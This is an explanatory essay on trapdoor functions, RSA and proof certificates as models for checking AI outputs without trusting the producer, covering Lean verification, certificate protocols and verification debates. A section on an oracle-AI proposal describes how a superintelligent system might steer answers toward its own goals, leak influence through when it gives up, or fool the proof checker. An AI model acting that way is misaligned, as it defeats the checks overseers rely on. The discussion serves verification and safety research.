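# The trapdoor function as a model for checking AI outputs without trusting their producer

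## What a trapdoor function is and what RSA lets a stranger check

A trapdoor function is one that anyone can compute but only the holder of a secret, called the trapdoor, can feasibly reverse. Such functions underlie public-key cryptography, in which a person publishes one key and keeps a matching key private. The best-known example is RSA, named after Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, who devised it at MIT in 1977.

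RSA lets a person check an answer they could not have found themselves. People who use AI systems are often in a similar position, because they have to decide whether to rely on a long proof or a large program from a model they cannot see inside. Here the *producer* is the AI system, or its operator, that supplies an output and may be wrong or dishonest; researchers who study proof systems call this role the "prover". The *verifier* decides whether to accept the output, usually with less computing power than the producer. How much of RSA the verifier can use depends on exactly what RSA establishes, which is less than people sometimes assume.

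### Diffie's challenger

*The First Ten Years of Public-Key Cryptography* (Diffie, 1988) traces the idea to two older security devices. One was a radar system for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones, which a group under Horst Feistel at the Air Force Cambridge Research Center worked on from 1952. The radar sends a random challenge, the aircraft encrypts it with a secret key, and the radar checks the encryption. Challenges never repeat, so an enemy gains nothing by replaying a recorded reply. But the radar needs the same key to check the reply, so an enemy who captures one radar can fool every other radar that uses that key.

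The other device protected passwords, and Roger Needham of Cambridge University seems to have been the first to use it. The computer puts each user's password through a function f that is easy to compute and hard to reverse, and stores only the result. At each login it applies f to whatever the user types and compares the result with the stored value. Someone who steals the stored values cannot log in with them, but an eavesdropper on the line can capture the password itself and reuse it, because it is the same every time.

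Each device therefore fails against the attack that the other resists. Diffie realized that he could have both protections if the challenger posed "questions that it was unable to answer, but whose answers it could judge". An enemy who captured such a challenger would gain no way to answer its questions, since it never held the means of answering them, and recording a reply would not help with the next challenge. He had in mind a function like Needham's with a trapdoor added. The challenger names a value and asks for an input that produces it. Only the trapdoor's owner can find one, and the challenger checks the reply by running the function forwards.

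Diffie was motivated partly by a dislike of intermediaries. He thought the great virtue of cryptography was that it required no trust in anyone outside the conversation, and he saw little point in strong ciphers if users had to share their keys with a central office that could be burgled or subpoenaed. This view proved productive, though he later called it a misunderstanding because it kept him from rediscovering the key distribution center, a workable conventional solution.

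### One-way functions and trapdoors

*New Directions in Cryptography* (Diffie and Hellman, 1976) defines a function f as *one-way* if f(x) is easy to compute for every input x, but finding any x with f(x) = y is computationally infeasible for almost every output y.

The words "almost every" matter in that sentence because a problem with a few hard cases and many easy ones gives little protection, since the challenger will usually pick an easy case. "Any" matters because an attacker does not have to recover the original input. Every input that gives y will pass the check. A function that sends everything to the same value has no inverse in the ordinary mathematical sense, but it is useless for this purpose because every input is a correct answer.

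A computation can be infeasible without being impossible. Diffie and Hellman pointed out that no public-key system can withstand unlimited computation, because the public information determines the secret and a long enough search will find it. Such a system's guarantees therefore hold only against opponents with bounded computing power.

A *trapdoor* is secret information that makes a particular one-way function easy to invert. The designer generates the function and the trapdoor together, and studying the finished function should not reveal the trapdoor. Diffie and Hellman compared this to a combination lock. A person who knows the combination can open in seconds a lock that would take a skilled locksmith hours, but loses that advantage if they forget the combination. Because the advantage comes from information rather than skill, trapdoors are attractive to anyone who has to check the work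 of a more capable party. The advantage lasts only as long as that party cannot solve the underlying problem without the trapdoor.

Even without a trapdoor, a one-way function f supports a kind of signature, in a scheme that Diffie and Hellman credit to Leslie Lamport. To sign a message of n bits, the signer prepares n pairs of random secrets and gives the receiver the value of f on each secret. For each bit of the message, the signer then reveals one secret from the corresponding pair, the first for a 0 and the second for a 1. The receiver applies f to the revealed secrets to read the message, but cannot alter any bit, because that would require the unrevealed secret from its pair. The scheme uses up secrets with every message and makes the message about a hundred times longer. With a trapdoor, the signer can sign every message using the same secret, without ever revealing it.

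### How RSA works

Diffie and Hellman had the concept of a trapdoor one-way function but no example. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman provided one in 1978 in *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-Key Cryptosystems*. Their function uses arithmetic modulo N, which keeps only the remainder after division by N. The owner of a key sets it up as follows.

1. Pick two large prime numbers p and q at random and keep them secret.
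2. Publish their product, N = pq.
3. Compute φ = (p − 1)(q − 1), pick a number e that shares no factor with φ, and publish e.
4. Find the number d for which ed is one more than a multiple of φ, that is, ed = 1 + kφ for some whole number k. Euclid's ancient algorithm for common divisors does this quickly. Keep d secret.

The public function takes x to x^e mod N. The owner reverses it by raising the result to the power d, again modulo N.

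Step 1 is feasible because finding primes is much easier than factoring. Rivest and colleagues estimated that finding a 100-digit prime would take about 115 tries with random odd numbers, using a test that doesn't factor them. The test is probabilistic, and its chance of error shrinks with repetition.

That raising to the power d undoes raising to the power e follows from Fermat's little theorem: if p is prime and does not divide x, then x^(p−1) leaves remainder 1 on division by p. Write out the double power:

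x^(ed) = x · x^(kφ) = x · (x^(p−1))^(k(q−1))

Modulo p the bracket equals 1, so x^(ed) and x have the same remainder on division by p. If p does divide x, both remainders are 0, so they still match. The same argument works for q. The difference x^(ed) − x is therefore a multiple of both primes, and hence of N, so a number x between 0 and N − 1 comes back unchanged. The order of the exponents makes no difference, so raising to the power e also undoes raising to the power d, which is the direction signatures depend on.

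Anyone who knows p and q can quickly compute φ and then d, so the factors are the real secret. Rivest and colleagues considered the possible shortcuts and argued that finding φ or d without first factoring N would be no easier than factoring it. Someone who found φ could factor N, because N − φ + 1 equals p + q, (p + q)² − 4N equals (p − q)², and the sum and difference together give both primes. Someone who found d could also factor N, because ed − 1 is a multiple of φ and Gary Miller had shown how to factor N from any such multiple.

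The remaining route for an attacker is to extract e-th roots modulo N without learning d. Rivest and colleagues conjectured that this is as hard as factoring but could not prove it, and ten years later Diffie reported that it was still unproven. Michael Rabin had found a variant of RSA, based on squaring, that is provably as hard to invert as N is to factor, but Diffie called it a two-edged sword. If any method of inverting the function also factors N, a challenger can square a number of its choosing, ask the key holder for a square root, and have an even chance of factoring N from the reply.

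No one has proved that factoring is hard. The US National Security Agency said on December 2, 2026 that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, according to PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). Paoletto (2026) noted in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that the agency did not name the systems.

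### The same scheme with N = 33

If p = 3 and q = 11, then N = 33 and φ = 2 × 10 = 20. The owner can choose e = 3, which shares no factor with 20. The matching d is 7, because 3 × 7 = 21 = 20 + 1. The owner publishes 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret.

A stranger now sends the challenge 5, which amounts to asking for a cube root of 5 modulo 33. The key holder computes 5^7 mod 33 in stages:

- 5² = 25
- 5⁴ = 25² = 625, which leaves 31
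- 5⁶ = 31 × 25 = 775, which leaves 16
- 5⁷ = 16 × 5 = 80, which leaves 14

The answer is 14. To check it, the stranger computes 14³ mod 33. The square of 14 is 196, which leaves a remainder of 31 when divided by 33, and 31 × 14 = 434 leaves a remainder of 5. The challenge was 5, so the answer is right. The check took two multiplications and used only the public numbers 33 and 3.

Numbers this small give no security. Anyone can easily factor 33 and work out d. Someone who couldn't factor it could cube 0, 1, 2 and so on, and would reach 14 on the fifteenth try. Even a random guess would be right one time in 33.

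Current recommendations for RSA keys start at 2,048 bits, or about 617 decimal digits. The public factoring records are well below that. A French and American team used 2,700 years of processor time, spread over tens of thousands of machines, to factor a 250-digit challenge number of 829 bits, according to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020). Eric Lu factored RSA-260, which has 862 bits, on September 3, 2026, according to *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (2026), an entry in PrimePages, an online catalogue of primes. In *New RSA number factored*, Cook rated an 862-bit key about as strong as a 74-bit key for a conventional cipher. Rivest and colleagues recommended 200 digits in 1978, when the fastest method they knew would have taken 3.8 billion years to factor a number that long at a million steps a second.

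Checking takes little computation, however large N is. Repeated squaring computes a power with at most two multiplications for each binary digit of the exponent, and with the usual public exponent of 65,537 the verifier needs seventeen. The key holder needs up to a few thousand, because d is about as long as N. This difference is partly a design choice. Rivest and colleagues picked d first and derived e from it, but most implementations today fix a small e first and derive d, which gives the verifier less work.

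### What the check establishes

The reply 14 supports two claims, but on very different grounds. One is that 14 is a cube root of 5 modulo 33, and the other is that whoever sent it holds the secret key.

In the theory of proofs, a checking procedure has *completeness* if it accepts true claims when the producer presents them honestly. It has *soundness* if it rejects false claims whatever the producer does. The *soundness error* is the largest probability that the procedure accepts a false claim. A *certificate* is extra data, supplied with an answer, that lets anyone check the answer by a fixed procedure.

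The number 14 is a certificate for the claim that 5 has a cube root modulo 33, because 14³ mod 33 is 5. This check has perfect completeness and perfect soundness. Its result doesn't depend on who supplied the number or how hard it was to find, and it wouldn't change if someone discovered how to factor large numbers instantly.

The claim that the producer holds the key is an inference. Its completeness still holds, because the argument from Fermat's theorem shows that a real key holder can always answer. Its soundness rests on the assumption that nobody without the key can take e-th roots modulo N, except by a lucky guess. A guess passes a random challenge with probability 1/N, which is negligible for a real key. Soundness that holds only while the producer cannot solve some hard problem is called *computational soundness*.

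If the producer chooses the challenge, it can pass the check without knowing the secret. It can cube 4 to get 64, which leaves 31 when divided by 33, and then present 4 as the answer to the challenge 31. It can also multiply old answers to make new ones. Since 14 answers 5, the product 14 × 14, which leaves 31, answers 5 × 5 = 25. Practical signature schemes block both tricks by first putting the message through a hash function, which turns it into a short digest that a forger cannot control.

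### Signing and encrypting

In a digital signature, the message M takes the place of the challenge. The message's producer uses the secret exponent d to compute the signature S = M^d mod N, then publishes M and S. Anyone can verify the signature without a secret by checking whether S^e mod N equals M.

Diffie and Hellman wanted such signatures to settle disputes. A dishonest stockbroker might forge orders from clients to cover unauthorized trading, or a client might disown a real order that lost money. A shared key cannot settle such a dispute, since either side could have written the message. Rivest and colleagues made the same point with the example of a judge. Convincing a judge that a message came from the sender is harder than satisfying the recipient, because the judge has to rule out that the recipient forged it. A third party who examines an AI system's output is in the same position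 as the judge.

However, the judge learns only who signed. If the key holder signs the false sentence "33 is a prime number", the signature still verifies, because the calculation uses M, S, e and N but doesn't test whether M is true. A valid signature on a model's answer would likewise show that the holder of a certain key issued it, whether the answer was right or wrong.

A valid signature does not prove that the key's owner signed, because a thief with a copy of the private exponent d can sign just as well. The verifier also has to know whose public key it is using. Rivest and colleagues noted that an intruder could impersonate the public directory of keys. They suggested that the directory sign its entries and that each new user receive the directory's own public key at a single in-person meeting.

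Encryption uses the same function, but the recipient holds the trapdoor instead of the party that produces the message. The sender looks up the recipient's public key and sends M^e mod N, and the recipient recovers M with d. Diffie remarked that a sender who loses the original text cannot get it back from the encrypted version.

Not every trapdoor function works for both encryption and signatures. Ralph Merkle built one from the knapsack problem. The public key is a list of whole numbers, and the sender encrypts a string of bits by adding up the numbers that the 1s select. Recovering the selection from the total is hard in general, but the owner made the list by disguising an easy one and can undo the disguise. This works well enough for private messages but adapts badly to signatures, because signing a message means inverting the number that represents it, and most numbers are not the sum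 of any selection from the list. RSA avoids this problem because its function is a permutation, so every number from 0 to N − 1 is the e-th power, modulo N, of exactly one number in that range. Questions used to check an AI system must also have answers, because a failure to answer an unanswerable question is no evidence against the producer.

### What an AI verifier would want to borrow

Four features of RSA would be useful to someone checking an AI system: checking a solution takes little computation, finding one takes a lot, a secret gives one side an advantage, and the check gives an exact result.

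An easy check and a hard solution are useful only together, and solving must take far more computation than checking. Diffie and Hellman illustrated this with a public-key system that they knew to be useless. It encrypts n bits by multiplying them by an n-by-n matrix, which takes about n² operations. An attacker has to invert the matrix, which takes about n³. The attacker therefore does only n times as much work as the user, and a ratio of a million would need blocks of a million bits.

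Merkle's earlier scheme for agreeing on a key in public had a similar gap. Diffie estimated that the two users would each compute for about a minute and an eavesdropper with the same equipment for about a year. That may be enough between equals, but half a million such machines would cut the year to about a minute, and the operator of a large AI system can easily outspend the person checking it by a factor like that. RSA's gap grows much faster with key size, at least against published methods of attack.

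The verdict is exact because S^e mod N either equals M or it does not. Two verifiers who run the calculation will agree, and neither has to judge quality or estimate a probability. This is possible because RSA defines a valid signature by an equation. A request for a good summary or a safe plan doesn't come with such an equation, so before anyone can check the output exactly, someone has to write a *specification*, a precise statement of what a correct output must satisfy.

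The remaining feature is the secret, and schemes for checking AI outputs differ in who holds it. Nobody, the verifier or the producer can hold it, and what a correct reply establishes depends on which. The small numbers from before are enough to show each case.

| Who holds the secret | Example with N = 33 | What a correct reply establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | The verifier asks for two factors of 33 and multiplies the reply, 3 and 11 | The answer is right, whoever found it |
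| The verifier | The verifier privately cubes 14 to get 5, asks for a cube root of 5, and compares the reply with 14 | The producer got this question right; its other answers remain unchecked |
| The producer | The producer uses d = 7 to answer the challenge 5, and anyone cubes the reply | The reply came from someone who can use the key |

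## Checking an answer without any secret

The simplest check in the example with N = 33 uses no secret. The verifier multiplies the proposed factors, 3 and 11, to see whether the product is 33. The result doesn't depend on who found the factors or how.

A more capable producer therefore doesn't make this kind of check less reliable. But the check only works for questions where the verifier has a fixed procedure for recognizing a right answer, and many questions have no such procedure.

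### Certificates and the class NP

Computer scientists call the class of claims with quickly checkable certificates NP. "Quickly" means in polynomial time: the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input, such as its square or cube. Kolli and Anand (2026), in *Verification in ML*, their notes on a lecture by the MIT cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, define the class through its verifier. A set L of true claims belongs to NP if there is a polynomial-time procedure V that takes a claim x and a proposed certificate w and meets two conditions:

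- Completeness: for every x in L, there is a certificate w, of length polynomial in the length of x, that V accepts.
- Soundness: for every x outside L, V rejects every w of such length.

The producer can take as long as it likes to find w. Only the verifier has to be fast.

Factoring fits this definition. For the claim that N is a product of two large primes, the certificate is the pair p and q, and the verifier multiplies them. (A careful verifier also tests that both are prime, which is quick too.)

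Another of Kolli and Anand's examples is graph isomorphism. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines, and two graphs are isomorphic if renumbering the points of one turns it into the other. Suppose the first graph has lines 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4, and the second has lines 2–4, 4–1 and 1–3. The producer offers the renumbering 1→2, 2→4, 3→1, 4→3. The verifier checks that each of the six pairs of points is joined in the first graph exactly when the renumbered pair is joined in the second. All six match, so the graphs are isomorphic. With n points there are about n²/2 pairs to check.

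Now suppose the producer claims that two graphs are *not* isomorphic. The obvious way to prove this is to try every renumbering and show that each one fails. Checking one renumbering of 20 points takes only 190 comparisons, but there are about 2.4 quintillion renumberings to check, compared with 24 for four points. If one graph has more lines than the other, counting the lines is enough to prove the claim. But two graphs can agree on everything that is easy to count and still not be isomorphic.

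The definition of NP is asymmetric in the same way. One valid certificate proves that something exists, but an invalid one doesn't rule out that another would work. Claims that no such thing exists therefore usually lack a short certificate, or at least an obvious one. Interactive proofs, in which the verifier asks random questions, can establish many of these claims with a small chance of error.

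People often want to check claims of this form about AI outputs, such as that a program has no security hole or that no input makes it lose data. A single counterexample refutes such a claim, but a software test tries only some of the possible inputs, so a program that passes may still have the fault.

A mathematical proof can sometimes settle infinitely many cases at once. For example, half a page is enough to prove that no fraction has a square equal to 2. A proof written out in full formal detail serves as the certificate w, and V is a program that checks each step. A true claim may have no proof of manageable length, but when a producer has found one, the verifier doesn't have to repeat the search.

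### What the Lean proof checker does

Mathematicians mostly use Lean for this. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as both a programming language and a proof assistant. Lean comes with Mathlib, a large library of formally verified mathematics.

A Lean file contains definitions, the statement of a theorem and a proof. Whoever writes the proof can use search programs of any complexity to fill in steps, but the result must be a complete proof in Lean's formal language. A program called the kernel checks whether the proof establishes the statement, given the definitions, earlier theorems and axioms that the file uses. The kernel needs no information about who or what wrote the proof.

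An author can leave a gap in a proof with the placeholder `sorry`, which Lean treats as an axiom. The editor puts a blue double tick beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted it, but the tick appears even if an earlier theorem the proof relies on contains a `sorry`. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore recommends printing the axioms a theorem depends on. An ordinary proof should depend on no axioms beyond three standard ones.

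That is enough for honest authors. The manual groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones, because their code might change the notation so that a statement looks like something else, or add a theorem that the kernel never checked. For these cases it recommends a tool called comparator.

1. The verifier writes a challenge file in a trusted environment. It contains the statement of the theorem, with `sorry` where the proof should go.
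2. The producer submits a solution file with the same statement and a proof.
3. Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox, an isolated area where hostile code can do no damage, and exports the finished proof.
4. Outside the sandbox, comparator checks that the two statements match exactly, along with every definition they use. It also checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms and that the kernel accepts it. In its strictest mode it runs several independently written kernels.

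The verifier still has to trust the sandbox, comparator itself and the kernels. AI agents have already found bugs in the kernels, according to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026). The verifier also has to trust Lean's logic, which is a modest demand because Benjamin Werner and Mario Carneiro showed that this logic is consistent if and only if standard set theory plus an assumption about very large infinite sets is consistent. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) refines their result. Finally, someone has to make sure that the challenge file states the intended theorem.

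Checking an answer can still take a lot of computing resources. Anthropic's model Claude wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that runs to 13 million lines, and the company asked the mathematician Kevin Buzzard to look at it. His own computer ran out of memory, and he declined to comment on the proof until he could compile it. He managed to do so after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

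### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two relied on the faulty construction.

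About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog about formal proof. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts included any Lean code.

The withdrawals are weak evidence for Lean, even though a sign error is the kind of mistake its kernel catches. Two of the three manuscripts were withdrawn because of the error in the first, so there was only one independent error. Since 55% of the manuscripts had no code, that error was more likely than not to be in one of them by chance. How the kernel works is a better reason to trust the manuscripts with code.

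Even that reason applies only after someone has done the checks. Xena pointed out that for many of the manuscripts, nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statement matched the written theorem or gone through the later steps. Buzzard had no reason to expect failures, and anyone is free to do the work. Until someone does, readers who are told that a result was "checked in Lean" have only a report of a check. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow in Montréal, similarly says that he believes claims verified in Lean but regards this as basically an appeal to authority. He doesn't consider himself to know a result until he has studied it and convinced himself.

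### Certificates for computed answers

Many answers are numbers from a long calculation, with no proof attached. The usual way to check one is to repeat the calculation. In 2026, Erich Kaltofen, a specialist in computer algebra, proposed that AI systems supply certificates for such results. Kaltofen's *Proof-of-work protocols for AI-generated solutions in mathematics* works through the example of the determinant of a very large matrix A with n rows and n columns of whole numbers. The determinant is a single number computed from all the entries, and its value alone does not show whether it is right.

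1. The producer states its answer, Δ.
2. The verifier picks a random prime p, and from here on both sides keep only remainders modulo p. If Δ is wrong, it differs from the true determinant by a number that has a limited supply of prime factors. A random p is unlikely to be one of them, so the error survives the change.
3. The producer multiplies A by a simple matrix whose determinant is easy to work out, and calls the result B. It sends the characteristic polynomial of B, which is the determinant of λI − B written as a polynomial in λ. It also sends the characteristic polynomial of C, which is B without its last row and column.
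4. The verifier picks a random number r. The producer replies with the list of numbers w that solves (rI − B)w = e, where e consists of zeros with a 1 at the end.
5. The verifier multiplies out the left side to confirm w. By a classical result called Cramer's rule, the last entry of w must equal the polynomial for C divided by the polynomial for B, both evaluated at r. False polynomials would pass this test for only a few values of r.
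6. The constant term of the polynomial for B gives the determinant of B, up to sign. Dividing out the simple matrix gives the determinant of A modulo p, and the verifier compares this with Δ.

The simple matrix is there to ensure that the two polynomials have no common factor. Otherwise, different polynomials could have the same ratio, and the test in step 5 would miss the difference.

The verifier's largest computation is multiplying an n × n matrix by a single column, which takes about n² multiplications. The textbook method of computing a determinant takes on the order of n³. For a matrix with 10,000 rows, that is roughly a hundred million operations compared with a trillion. The same gap was too small for Diffie and Hellman's matrix cipher, but it is enough here because the verifier wants the producer to succeed and only needs to avoid computing the determinant itself.

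The producer must fix its answer before it learns p, because otherwise it could add a multiple of p to the true determinant and pass. If the two sides can't talk to each other, the producer can generate p and r by hashing its earlier messages, so it can't know either value before it has settled on those messages. Kaltofen also suggests an online server that hands out random numbers and records the time, so a verifier can later confirm that the producer fixed its answer first.

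The protocol works the same way whether the producer is dishonest or mistaken, which suits an AI system that sometimes gets a step wrong. However, each kind of calculation needs its own protocol. This one certifies the determinant of whatever matrix the verifier supplied, so the certificate would still be valid if an engineer set up the wrong matrix for a bridge.

### The statement and what its author meant

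Mathematicians run into the same difficulty with Lean. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. Lean accepts this as well-formed, but it is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

This slip would do little harm, since nobody could prove the false statement. A slip that weakens the theorem is worse, because the weaker a theorem is, the easier it is to prove. If the author had required n to be at least 3 and also at most 2, no n would qualify, so the statement would be trivially true and the kernel would rightly accept a proof of a line or two.

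An expert can spot either slip in two lines of code, but some statements are far longer. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib when Xena described it. The company Axiom announced a verified proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions determine what Axiom's statement means, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. He thought the strongest evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it. The proof is some evidence, because a wrong entry in the list would probably make the theorem false and therefore unprovable. But relying on it reverses the usual order, in which people agree on a statement before asking for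 a proof.

Sometimes nobody has tried to match the code to the paper. Xena counted 290 OpenAI theorems as having Lean code, but for about 38 of them the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had said only that the code went with the paper, but a reader who saw them side by side could easily assume that the code proved the main theorem.

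OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, shows how much a written proof and a Lean proof can differ. The company announced solutions that blow up in finite time, meaning that some quantity in the flow grows without limit, and published a written proof along with a Lean version. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that the two don't correspond, so the Lean check doesn't establish that the written argument is correct. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, call the written proof mostly incomprehensible, but think the Lean version leaves little doubt that the solution is correct. These views are compatible. A verifier who wants to know only whether the theorem is true can ignore the prose and read the formal statement, but the kernel's check is much less useful for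 understanding why it is true.

Bastounis and colleagues also rank problems by how far they lie beyond ordinary computation. The halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops, has rank 1, and no program can solve it in general. A faithful translation of mathematical prose requires resolving its ambiguities, and they prove that this problem has no finite rank. No method can therefore work for every text, but a mathematician may still be able to settle what a particular sentence means, especially if its author is available to ask.

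Even a faithful translation may answer the wrong question, because the people who set a problem can fail to write down what they meant to ask. In September 2026, Howlett reported in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seemed eligible for the million-dollar Navier–Stokes prize only through a controversial loophole.

The LessWrong post *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* offers a bet that within a year someone will publish an AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator but is flawed, through either a subtle misstatement or a bug in Lean, and that the flaw will take at least 48 hours to be found after at least two experienced Lean programmers have begun discussing the proof.

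### Aaronson's objection

The gap is much wider outside mathematics. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who worked on AI alignment at OpenAI for two years, recalls that the team there was interested in theorems about how a weak verifier could force a powerful, untrustworthy producer to tell the truth. He points out in *Theory and AI Alignment* that these theorems all assume the claim has already been stated mathematically. He asks how anyone would do that for "this AI will be nice and will do what I want", and suggests that this is about 90% of the problem. He still hopes the theorems will be useful.

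One response is to formalize a small part of the wish, but the parts people most want tend to be claims that something never happens, and such claims often have no obvious certificate. Aaronson describes such a question from Paul Christiano, who was then at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group. It concerns a neural network that takes 2n bits as input and outputs n numbers. An input is bad if all n numbers are negative. If the network's weights are random and the signs of its outputs behave like coin flips, about one input in 2ⁿ is bad. There are 2²ⁿ inputs, so about 2ⁿ of them are bad, and a network with none would be a remarkable coincidence.

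Anyone can prove that a bad input exists by producing one. Christiano conjectures that networks with no bad inputs also have a short certificate, which would distinguish them from random networks with, say, 99% confidence. Aaronson is skeptical. He suspects that a network with no bad inputs may, by default, lack them "for some totally inscrutable and obfuscated reason". If he is right, a network could have no bad inputs and its producer would still have no short way to convince anyone of that.

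### Whether checking is easier than producing

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that people who try to outsource intellectual work they couldn't have done themselves run into trouble by default, because they can't tell good work from bad. He disputes that checking work is generally easier than doing it, which people who hope to hand difficult research to AI systems often assume.

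The standard reply is that people outsource such work all the time, and most office jobs depend on it. No one person could design a modern phone or airliner, yet both work, and the managers in charge didn't need to master every component.

Wentworth accepts that outsourcing often succeeds, but he explains the successes differently. He says that much of the work is standardized, and that experts can to some extent tell when other experts are getting it wrong, even if the client can't. For example, placebos easily fool patients, but other doctors have at least some idea of what should work. Where neither condition holds, he expects results like those of his uncle, who runs a septic business and hired someone to write a customer-tracking app. The app was slow and full of bugs. A critic objected that no one needs to know how to code to notice that. Wentworth agreed and said that his uncle had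 noticed, but only after paying for the app. His uncle couldn't identify a competent developer beforehand, and couldn't afford to keep paying for whole apps until he got a good one.

Another critic proposed that a non-expert can outsource even novel work if the task is achievable and the client can recognize success, describe the goal, and make a believable offer to pay for it. President Kennedy could have offered $500 million for a moon landing without knowing anything about rockets, because anyone could see whether the astronauts had landed. The same critic argued that without a way to verify a solution to AI alignment, nobody should trust one from human researchers either. Wentworth replied that people can verify more as they come to understand the problem better. He didn't think they could avoid having to understand it by outsourcing the design of the verification method, since judging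 that design takes the same understanding.

The two sides agree that a reliable check makes outsourcing safe, but disagree about how often a non-expert has one. The theory of NP doesn't settle this because it covers only claims that come with a fast checking procedure, which most office work lacks.

The examples suggest where each side is right. One observation can show that something happened, such as a moon landing, but a client who clicks around for an afternoon can't establish that an app never loses a customer's record. Lean supports the optimists because mathematicians now accept a Navier–Stokes proof that they could not have found and can barely read. It also supports Wentworth, because someone has to understand the formal statement, and few people can when a theorem rests on thousands of lines of definitions.

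### An AI that answers only checkable questions

If some questions have reliable checks, one could build a very powerful AI and ask it only those questions. *Super intelligent AIs that don't require alignment*, a post on the same forum, develops this idea. An AI with several acceptable answers can choose among them according to its own goals, so the post proposes asking only questions that have a single right answer and for which people can tell whether the AI is lying.

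The first design is a theorem-proving oracle. The AI receives a statement and looks for a proof or a disproof. An automatic checker examines the result, and people see only one of three messages: proved, disproved or gave up. They never see the proof, so nothing hidden in it can reach them. The AI could still influence the world by choosing when to give up, so its operators shut it down if it gives up more than 1% of the time. The author considers this design far too inefficient, because each run of a superhuman system yields at most one bit of information.

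The second design returns the solution itself, for any problem whose solutions are quick to check. It is much more useful, but most such problems have many solutions. If asked for a program that sorts a list and a proof that it sorts correctly, the AI could supply a program that sorts perfectly and also starts a nuclear war. The proof would be valid, because the specification covered only sorting.

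The author proposes disguising the questions. People would translate each problem into one about matching two graphs, shuffle the numbering of the points at random, and undo the shuffle when the answer came back. An AI that couldn't tell what a question was about couldn't steer its answer towards a goal in the world. The post makes a technical slip by defining the matching as graph isomorphism, because nobody has shown that every problem with quickly checkable solutions translates into that. Every such problem does translate into the related problem of finding one graph inside another, and the same shuffling works for it.

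The disguise is the weaker part of the proposal. The author concedes that if many questions contained a large common text, such as all of Wikipedia, a superintelligent system might recognize it and work out the shuffle. One commenter considered this the main flaw, because an AI that knows enough about the world can guess what lies behind the question, and people can then only hope that it doesn't care. Another objected that the proposal assumes perfect computer security, when the AI's hardware is part of the world that its answers affect and the AI might learn to fool the proof checker. This commenter concluded that building a safe superintelligent solver would require solving alignment first, although a weaker solver might help with parts of the problem.

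The post also acknowledges that the scheme would probably be less efficient than other kinds of AI, and so of little use in a race to build the most capable system. It doesn't offer a method for turning a request in ordinary language into a formal specification, but it suggests looking for a numerical measure of how closely a specification matches an English description, and then asking the AI for a specification that scores well.

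## When the verifier holds the secret

In that proposal, the verifier keeps the shuffled numbering secret from the producer, but this only hides what a question is about. A secret can also help the verifier judge the reply. The closest working precedent is in quantum computing, where a classical (ordinary) computer can test a quantum computer that it might be unable to simulate.

### Testing a quantum computer

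A quantum computer stores data in qubits. Until someone measures it, a qubit can be in a superposition, or combination, of 0 and 1, and a row of qubits can be in a superposition of many numbers. Physicists expect quantum computers to do some calculations vastly faster than classical ones, which makes the results hard to check. In one common demonstration, the machine draws samples from a complicated probability distribution, and a classical computer would take exponentially long to confirm that the samples are right. Having the machine factor a large number would avoid this problem, since anyone can check the answer by multiplying the factors. But the number of elementary operations, or gates, needed to factor an n-bit number grows like n² log n.

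*Classically-Verifiable Quantum Advantage from a Computational Bell Test* (Kahanamoku-Meyer, Choi and colleagues, 2021) proposed a test that needs fewer gates, with the number growing like n log n. It uses x² mod N, the function behind Rabin's variant of RSA, where N is the product of two secret primes.

The squares of the numbers from 0 to 7 leave remainders 0, 1, 4, 9, 1, 10, 6 and 4 when divided by N = 15, so 2 and 7 both give 4. Anyone who knows both roots can factor 15. The difference of their squares, 49 − 4 = 45, is a multiple of 15, and it equals (7 − 2) × (7 + 2) = 5 × 9. Neither 5 nor 9 is a multiple of 15, so each must share a prime factor with 15, and the greatest common divisor of 5 and 15 is 5. Cryptographers call two inputs with the same output a claw. For a large N, finding a claw is as hard as factoring.

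The test goes like this:

1. The verifier picks primes p and q, keeps them secret, and sends N = pq.
2. The machine prepares a superposition of every x up to N/2 and computes x² mod N for all of them together. It measures the result, which gives a single value y, say 4, and sends y to the verifier. The input qubits are now in a superposition of just 2 and 7.
3. The verifier uses p and q to find both roots. Modulo 3, the number 4 has the roots 1 and 2, and modulo 5 it has the roots 2 and 3. The numbers below 15 that match one root from each list are 2, 7, 8 and 13, and only 2 and 7 are below N/2.
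4. The verifier tosses a coin. On heads, it asks the machine to measure the input qubits. The machine gets 2 or 7 at random, and the verifier squares the reply to see whether it gives 4.
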